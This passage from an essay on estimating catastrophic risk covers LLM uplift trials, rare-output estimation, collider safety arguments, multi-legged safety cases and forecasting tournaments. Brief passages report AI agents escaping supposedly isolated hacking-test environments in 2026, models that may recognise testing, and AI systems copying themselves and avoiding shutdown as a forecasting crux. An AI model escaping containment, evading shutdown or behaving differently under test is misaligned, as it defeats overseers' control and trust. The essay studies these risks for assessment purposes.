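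Other results point to a modest benefit. The LLM group succeeded more often at four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%). The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the LLM group completed the step. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that LLMs multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few participants had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned one.

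How far should this move an uplift parameter? Suppose an assessor had thought that LLMs double a novice's chance of success, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 8 times. Working with logarithms, so that doubling and halving count equally, she can average her earlier estimate with the trial's, weighting each by 1 ÷ its variance:

| Evidence | Estimated uplift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 2.0 times | 0.5–8 |
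| With the main result | 1.2 times | 0.5–2.9 |
| With the pooled result instead | 1.5 times | 0.8–2.7 |
| With the pooled result, for a newer model | 1.7 times | 0.6–4.8 |

She can't use both results together, because they come from the same participants. Either one lowers her estimate and makes very large uplifts look much less likely, but neither establishes that LLMs are useless to novices.

The last row assumes a 95% chance that a newer model's uplift is between a quarter and four times that of a mid-2025 model. The trial is then weaker evidence, and a nearly fivefold uplift remains possible. An assessor who expects newer models to help more should arrive at an even higher estimate. The trial also tested novices who had eight weeks and no human help, so it provides little information about trained biologists or a well-funded group.

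The result is compatible with the fivefold increase in the experts' forecasts, because AI could also lead more people to try and help them make better plans. But it is a reason not to treat a high score on a troubleshooting test as proof that a model helps people do lab work. The participants struggled to get accurate answers for the cloning task, where the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

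### Estimating a model's rare failures

For some failures, researchers can try to estimate a small probability from the AI model itself. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem as follows. Let D be a distribution of inputs, M(x) the model's output for an input x, and C a test that returns 1 if the output is of the unwanted kind. The aim is to estimate

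P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a failure is to try n inputs and count the failures. If the true probability is far below 1/n, the count will almost always be zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. So Wu and Hilton look for methods that use fewer samples, starting with the simple case where the unwanted output is a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step.

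These probabilities matter because people use language models so often. If a model fails once in ten million uses, a billion uses will produce about 100 failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ by breaking the rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose an analyst scores how close each output comes to the failure. One input in ten passes the first score level, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on. If the sixth level is the failure itself, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per level, the analyst needs about 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need millions to see a few failures. The difficulty is generating new inputs at each level that still follow the original distribution.

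The same paper introduces a new scoring rule for such estimates. Under a squared-error score like the Brier score, an estimate of 10⁻⁵ when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ receives a penalty of only about 10⁻¹⁰, although the estimate is 10,000 times too high.

All this assumes that the analyst can specify D. Suppose a model fails once in a billion ordinary requests but once in a hundred requests from people trying to make it fail. If only one request in 1,000 is hostile, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the rate for ordinary requests. Attackers also change their requests as they learn what works, so no fixed distribution describes them for long. An AI agent that acts over many steps affects its own later inputs, which makes D even harder to specify. A dangerous plan is also much harder to test for than a single token. Even a perfect estimate would give only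 the probability of an output, and the analyst would still need the other parameters to estimate the harm.

### Saturated benchmarks and added opinion

Critics of SaferAI's approach can object that benchmarks become saturated and that the mapping from scores to harm adds only opinion. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. In the Cybench exercise, Group A put the parameter at 72% and Group B put it at 38% for a model that can solve the hardest puzzle, and a far more capable model would get the same figures. After saturation, the mapping gives at best a minimum for that parameter, and replacing the benchmark requires asking the experts again.

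Both objections came up at the workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues describe. Participants worried about saturation, that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that developers may tune models to the tests. The report accepts much of the complaint about opinion. It describes expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for weak evaluations, and warns that relying on it too heavily moves uncertainty into subjective judgement without reducing it. The concession is significant because several of the report's authors work at SaferAI.

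The workshop also raised two problems that would remain even with perfect benchmarks. The first is that analysts can model only a few scenarios, so many of the resulting totals are best read as lower bounds. Lower bounds are enough for comparing defences, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe needs an upper bound. The second is that most models treat their parameters as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and estimating each correlation would require yet more judgement.

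In the hospital example, suppose AI gives attackers either weak help, with 4 attacks per group and a 4% success rate, or strong help, with 12 attacks per group and a 12% success rate. If the two are equally likely, the averages are still 8 attacks and 8%, but the expected damage is $216 million instead of $173 million. If the help is strong, the expected damage is $389 million.

Anyone who calls a model dangerous or harmless because of its benchmark score is assuming some mapping from scores to harm. Asking for that mapping explicitly, as a number, still has the advantage that an experiment can test it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing individual parameters with the results of randomised trials.

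One of SaferAI's models also implies that the number of ransomware attacks combining data theft with encryption will rise substantially per criminal group once AI systems saturate BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms that track attacks to notice. If it doesn't appear, the model's estimate of attacks per group was probably too high. If it does, the cause will be harder to establish, because AI systems and criminals' methods will both have changed in the meantime.

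## What if the argument behind a small probability is wrong?

A calculated probability is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show that this matters most when the calculated figure is tiny. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that its argument contains a serious flaw is probably far greater, even if the argument looks flawless.

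Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The chance that a reader wants is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

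The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If better calculations lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

Doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The same doubts would hardly change a calculated risk of 10%.

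### Flaws of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly to the case at hand, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. With T, M and C for the claims that each part is good enough,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's heat, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a mistake in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and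 another was designed for metric ones.

To judge how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations.
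- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation has been judged not unreasonable. But the error rates behind that figure do not come from safety arguments in physics, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. An assessor who counts every slip as a flaw must pair a high probability of a flaw, P(not A), with a low probability of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X|not A), because most slips are harmless. One who counts only serious flaws must pair a low P(not A) with a high P(X|not A). Combining the high P(not A) from the first definition with the high P(X|not A) from the second would greatly exaggerate the risk.

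### How physicists argued that colliders are safe

Particle colliders smash particles together at enormous energies. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes public worries in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then about to start up on Long Island. Similar worries followed about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Critics feared three things:

- a bubble of "true vacuum", a more stable state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way
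- a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself
- a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and swallow it

The main reply is that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, multiplied the rate of such hits per square centimetre by the Earth's surface area and its age in seconds:

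5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² hits

The LHC's two main detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions over the whole programme. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 such programmes on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area. By the rule of three, a billion harmless programmes would put the risk from one more below 3 in a billion, if the natural and artificial collisions were alike in every way that matters.

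Beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave a new particle moving slowly, but a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass through the Earth without doing harm.

For strangelets, Brookhaven's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied on the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. This argument required assuming that collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon resemble those between gold nuclei at RHIC, and that some strangelets would be slow enough to survive in lunar rock. Ellis and colleagues report that later measurements at RHIC, including collisions of copper, which is close to iron in mass, supported both assumptions.

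Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built the case about black holes in layers, each of which assumes that the one before has failed:

1. Microscopic black holes should decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If they don't decay, they should usually carry an electric charge. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived for billions of years.
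3. If they neither decay nor keep their charge, their growth depends on how far the stronger gravity of extra dimensions reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the solar system's lifetime to grow large inside the Earth. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

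The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so at least one argument applies at any distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the worst case, which was the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. They gave no probability of disaster and concluded that there was no significant risk.

Such arguments don't automatically extend to a more powerful collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to redo the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

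### Errors in the collider arguments

An influential analysis of RHIC by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

Critics found errors in the safety arguments for RHIC. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to the same analysis's claim that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. A risk equal to the bound would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the reviewers wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew this after Kent's criticism.

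In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in its safety argument. The argument did not account for the anthropic shadow, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Three errors in such a small literature suggest that 1 in 1,000 is too low for P(not A), at least if A covers the interpretation of the result as well as the physics. But none of the corrections revealed a danger, which is some evidence that P(X|not A) is small. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) describes the general problem that an institution can endorse a true claim in a fragile way, so that a small change in the data or the model would have given it false reassurance.

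Ord and colleagues then applied their formula to the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk must stay below

1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and said the safety report should not be the final word. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, because a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly not have led to a disaster either.

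### The risk if the argument fails

The formula gives very different answers depending on P(X|not A). The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A flaw in the argument doesn't show that the danger is high, just as a weak safety case doesn't. P(X|not A) should be the probability the assessor would give without the argument, based on any other reasons for thinking the activity safe. For the LHC to cause a disaster, extra dimensions of a suitable size would have to exist, and black holes would have to form, fail to decay, lose their charge, stay trapped in the Earth and grow quickly. A mistake about white dwarfs would remove one reason for thinking the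 LHC safe, but the others would remain.

The defenders' best reply is that even if one argument is wrong, other obstacles would still have to fail before a catastrophe could happen. The Brookhaven review set out where and how the known laws of physics would have to be wrong for its bounds not to hold. Ellis and colleagues add that no consistent theory is known in which black holes are stable, neutral and able to grow. If the flaw is a slip in one calculation, these obstacles justify putting P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is wrong, far below 0.15%. The reply is weaker if the flaw is in the theory, because physicists use the same theory to judge how unlikely the remaining obstacles are to fail.

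The physicists who worked on the first atomic bombs faced the same problem. Konopinski and colleagues argued that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They gave no number for it. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, later reportedly said the risk had been calculated at slightly below three in a million. When Kent asked about this figure, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up. A made-up value for P(X|not A) is no better than any other made-up figure, so an assessor should give a range for it and explain her reasons.

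### Does the formula make everything look dangerous?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

This answer could also help the collider's defenders. Kent points out that physics research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, which would weigh against the small chance of disaster. For pencils, the long record of dropped objects is a better answer, because it directly limits how large the risk could be, without any theory of how a pencil might cause a catastrophe. Cosmic rays provide a similar record for colliders, but physicists need a long argument to show that the two kinds of collision are comparable. The formula is therefore most useful for activities that are new in some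 relevant way and for which someone has suggested a specific way they could cause disaster.

It also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take the one in a billion at face value. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Two arguments instead of one

The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second argument, or "leg", adds to confidence. In one example, the claim is that a protection system's software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the software passes 4,603 tests without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident in the claim, provided that the tests represent real use. If there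 is a 1% chance that they don't, and the claim is assumed to be false in that case, the doubt doubles to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't reduce the added doubt, but a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification might, because it depends on the specification being right rather than on the tests representing real use.

Let a be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumption is true, p the chance that one leg's assumption is false, and r the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. If the claim is false whenever no leg has a true assumption, the doubt is at most

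one leg: a × (1 − p) + p

two legs: a × (1 − r) + r

With a and p both at 10%, the confidence is:

| | Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | – | 81% |
| Two legs, as if independent | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two legs, partly shared weakness | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two legs that always fail together | 10% | 81% |

Confidence can't exceed 90% here because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs are no better than one.

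The one-in-a-billion report could include a second argument that is also flawed 1 time in 1,000. The risk would then be 1 in 1,000 if both arguments are flawed, and one in a billion otherwise.

| Arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two, with independent flaws | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
| Two, where the second is flawed in a tenth of the cases in which the first is | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
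| Two, where the second is flawed in half of those cases | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |

A second argument cuts the risk by a factor of about 500 if it is independent of the first, but by a factor of only about ten if the two share a tenth of their flaws.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think real arguments are rarely independent, because finding one false assumption suggests that the experts don't understand the system well. Even separate research groups can go wrong together, as climate models that share assumptions do. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had repeatedly overstated their accuracy.

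Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study arguments with two legs, testing and proof. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the separate doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt was 0.02% if the method for judging the test results was still right when the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the method was wrong too.

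A favorable result from a second leg of the argument can even lower confidence slightly. The network assumes that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification, so a pass is some evidence that the specification is wrong. If the misunderstanding behind a wrong specification would probably have spoiled the tests too, a pass also lowers confidence in the tests. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

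The first two layers of the black-hole argument may be better than independent. Black holes would lose their charge through a process that relies on principles very similar to those behind their decay, so if physicists are wrong about the decay, the black holes probably keep their charge too, and the second layer applies. But Kent warns that the theoretical and observational arguments about colliders are not fully independent, because physicists need theory to turn observations of the Moon or stars into a bound on the risk.

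### A failed premise in tests of AI agents

In 2026, AI developers tested their agents' hacking abilities in environments they believed were isolated from the outside world. Some of the agents reached the systems of real organisations.

When one premise fails, an assessor should become less confident in similar premises. Suppose she was 99% sure that developers check isolation well, so that it fails 1 time in 1,000, and allowed a 1% chance that they check it badly, so that it fails 1 time in 10. She would put the chance of isolation failing in a given environment at about 0.2%. After one failure, good and bad checking are about equally likely, and her estimate for the next environment rises to 5%. She should also become less confident in other premises that the same teams check in the same way, such as that monitoring will catch an agent's attack or that an emergency shutdown will work.

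The increase would be much too large if she had ignored many successes. If the failed environment was one of 100 and the other 99 had held, bad luck would be the better explanation, and her estimate would be about 0.1%. But an environment that no agent tried to leave doesn't count as a success, because its isolation was never tested. Developers who want credit for their record therefore need to report how often agents tried to get out and how often they succeeded.

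## Do argument and discussion make the estimates more accurate?

Arguments, panels and debates take up a lot of experts' time, and people usually justify them by saying they lead to better probabilities. That justification depends on three claims: that discussion brings experts' estimates closer together, that it makes them more accurate, and that people who are accurate about events they can check are also accurate about catastrophes. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. For example, a panel can agree on a wrong answer, and someone who forecasts elections well may know nothing useful about extinction.

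The evidence is most encouraging for short-term forecasts. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams forecast events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to work alone and without training. The team's best methods of combining forecasts did 60% better than the simple average of that control group. But those methods differed from the control group's average in several ways, so the 60% doesn't measure the effect of discussion alone.

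The same methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This measure is useful for elections but not for rare disasters. Until a disaster happens, a forecaster is on the right side of 50% whether they give every disaster a 10% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its tournament on extinction risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters judged the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first made forecasts in private, then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised them again in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and FRI paid cash prizes to those whose teammates found their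 explanations most useful.

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
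| Human extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about the same |

The last row shows that the two groups agreed about asteroid strikes, which have left a record both could use. The experts therefore did not give higher numbers for everything. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so different views of how fragile the world is in general may explain part of the gap on AI.

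FRI's Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". On extinction caused by AI, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

Argument may not have caused even that modest convergence. Karger mentions that growing public attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts during those months. A reader of FRI's announcement also puts the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts left early, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

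The format also made it harder for discussion to improve the estimates. In comments on the announcement, participants recall waiting more than a week for replies and working in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider why four months of paid argument changed so few minds. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that those most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that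 AI will become dangerous only after 2030 would make the same forecasts.

### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

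| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result was between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. A combined ratio of perhaps 4 to 1 is easier to defend.

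With equal weight, the two estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI, 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the other group, average 1.7%. Giving the experts four times the weight raises the average to 2.5%, and no weighting can raise it above 3%. Giving them more weight also assumes that skill at predicting results on mathematics tests carries over to predicting extinction.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but they were more accurate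 only on AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Neither group beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much clearer benefit than any benefit from debate found in the tournament.

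FRI also checked whether participants' accuracy was related to their views of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the record so far gives almost no reason to trust the worried participants over the unworried ones, or the reverse. Karger had expected a muddled result, because an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first and people who disagreed greatly about 2100 had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years.

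The institute has continued to survey experts on AI, and it concludes from its 2025 and 2026 panel surveys that the median expert is probably still underestimating progress. Faster progress is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner. FRI's next experiment mainly addressed a separate question, how dangerous those systems would be.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that FRI ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, were concerned about this risk. The study defined an existential catastrophe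 as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

Drawing on lessons from the tournament, FRI had moderators lead about 35 hour-long video calls between pairs from opposite sides, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on the risk and questioned specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

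| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of those six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had responded to AI, which was news from outside the project. After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic's estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group.

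Each side could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. Nor does the possibility that a few people would survive in remote places, because the median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was still 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI systems would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

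The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and added other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population. The medians were then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues infer that much of the dispute is about timing. That is plausible, since the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. But FRI changed the period and the list of harms at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the narrower gap.

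The participants also differed over what counts as evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, such as Carlsmith's. Sceptics distrusted such arguments for forecasting anything, and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Organising these arguments better will do little to persuade people who distrust all arguments of this kind.

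Adversarial collaborations often fail to win over opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their own collaborations had shifted someone's beliefs, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which is progress that a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show.

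### Scoring a crucial question

The participants' main task was to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked them by how much each answer could be expected to change a person's forecast, based on the size and likelihood of the change.

In one illustration, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

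The value of the answer can be measured with the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes her own forecast p expects a penalty of

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At 25%, H is 0.562. Once she knows the answer to the crux, she will expect on average

0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%) = 0.533

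The crux is therefore worth 0.029. A perfect oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. Rosenberg and colleagues report that at least half the participants in each group had at least one question worth 5–10% as much as an oracle.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. By the same calculation, the question was worth less than 2% of an oracle to them. Even a tenfold increase in risk adds little to this score if the person thinks the finding that would cause it will almost certainly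 not happen.

The researchers also scored each question by how much its answer would narrow the gap between two opponents' estimates. The METR question scored highest and was expected to narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

There is a mathematical reason why such figures are small. Take a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% who both give a crux a 20% chance. If it happens, they move to 45% and 5%, and if it doesn't, to 20% and zero. The gap will be 40 points or 20 points, and its expected size is

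0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24 points

which is exactly the gap they have now. Whatever numbers replace these, two people who agree on the chance of the crux and obey the laws of probability can't expect their gap in percentage points to shrink. They can expect to converge only if they also disagree about how likely the crux is, because then the answer will count against one of them. An analyst who wants to settle a dispute should therefore look for events that one side expects and the other doesn't.

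The two groups' best questions were mostly different. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, and sceptics from new lethal technologies or real displays of harmful power-seeking. Each group would also learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind is a sign of surprising new evidence.

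### Does skill on test questions carry over?

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on checkable seed questions deserve more weight on the real ones. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a dispute about this assumption that was still open 25 years after the method appeared. Bolger and Rowe argue that the seed questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so a cautious person who knows little about volcanoes could outscore a volcanologist whose ranges are slightly too narrow. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think experts will lose it on the real questions.

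An analyst can test part of the dispute by calculating the weights from half of the seed questions and checking whether the weighted panel beats a plain average on the other half. A success would show that the weights reflect lasting differences between experts rather than luck. But both halves consist of questions with known answers, so the test would not resolve Bolger and Rowe's objection, which is about applying the weights to questions that nobody can answer yet.

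Rae and Alexander accept that good elicitation and combining several experts can improve judgements. They found no evidence that complicated processing, such as fuzzy algorithms or neural networks, does better than simple ways of combining estimates. They consider three possible sources of an expert's advantage: information that others lack, an understanding of the causes at work, and unusual skill at extending past patterns. All three help least when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the mechanism well. The advantage is most plausible for local mechanisms that engineers understand, such as a valve that might stick, so by that standard an engineer deserves more trust on one branch of a fault tree than on the chance that civilisation ends.

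Similar doubts apply to techniques for organising an argument. In argument mapping, people draw claims, reasons and objections as a diagram. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, which intelligence analysts use, people list several explanations, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. A fair test would give the same evidence to randomly chosen groups, have only some of them use the technique, and compare how accurate their estimates were, not just how clear their reports were.

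The second technique can also mislead if analysts only count the facts against each explanation, without weighing them. Suppose three facts count slightly against explanation A, each being 0.8 times as likely if A is true as if it is false. One fact counts heavily against explanation B, being 0.05 times as likely if B is true as if it is false. Counting favours B, because it has fewer facts against it. But if the facts are independent, A's odds fall only to about half their earlier value (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), while B's fall to a twentieth.

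### Why small probabilities can hardly be scored

The direct way to find out whether discussion improves estimates of catastrophe is to score them, but ordinary scores barely register errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the Brier score penalises her on average by (p − q)² more than someone who knew the true chance. The extra penalty under the logarithmic score is

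p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

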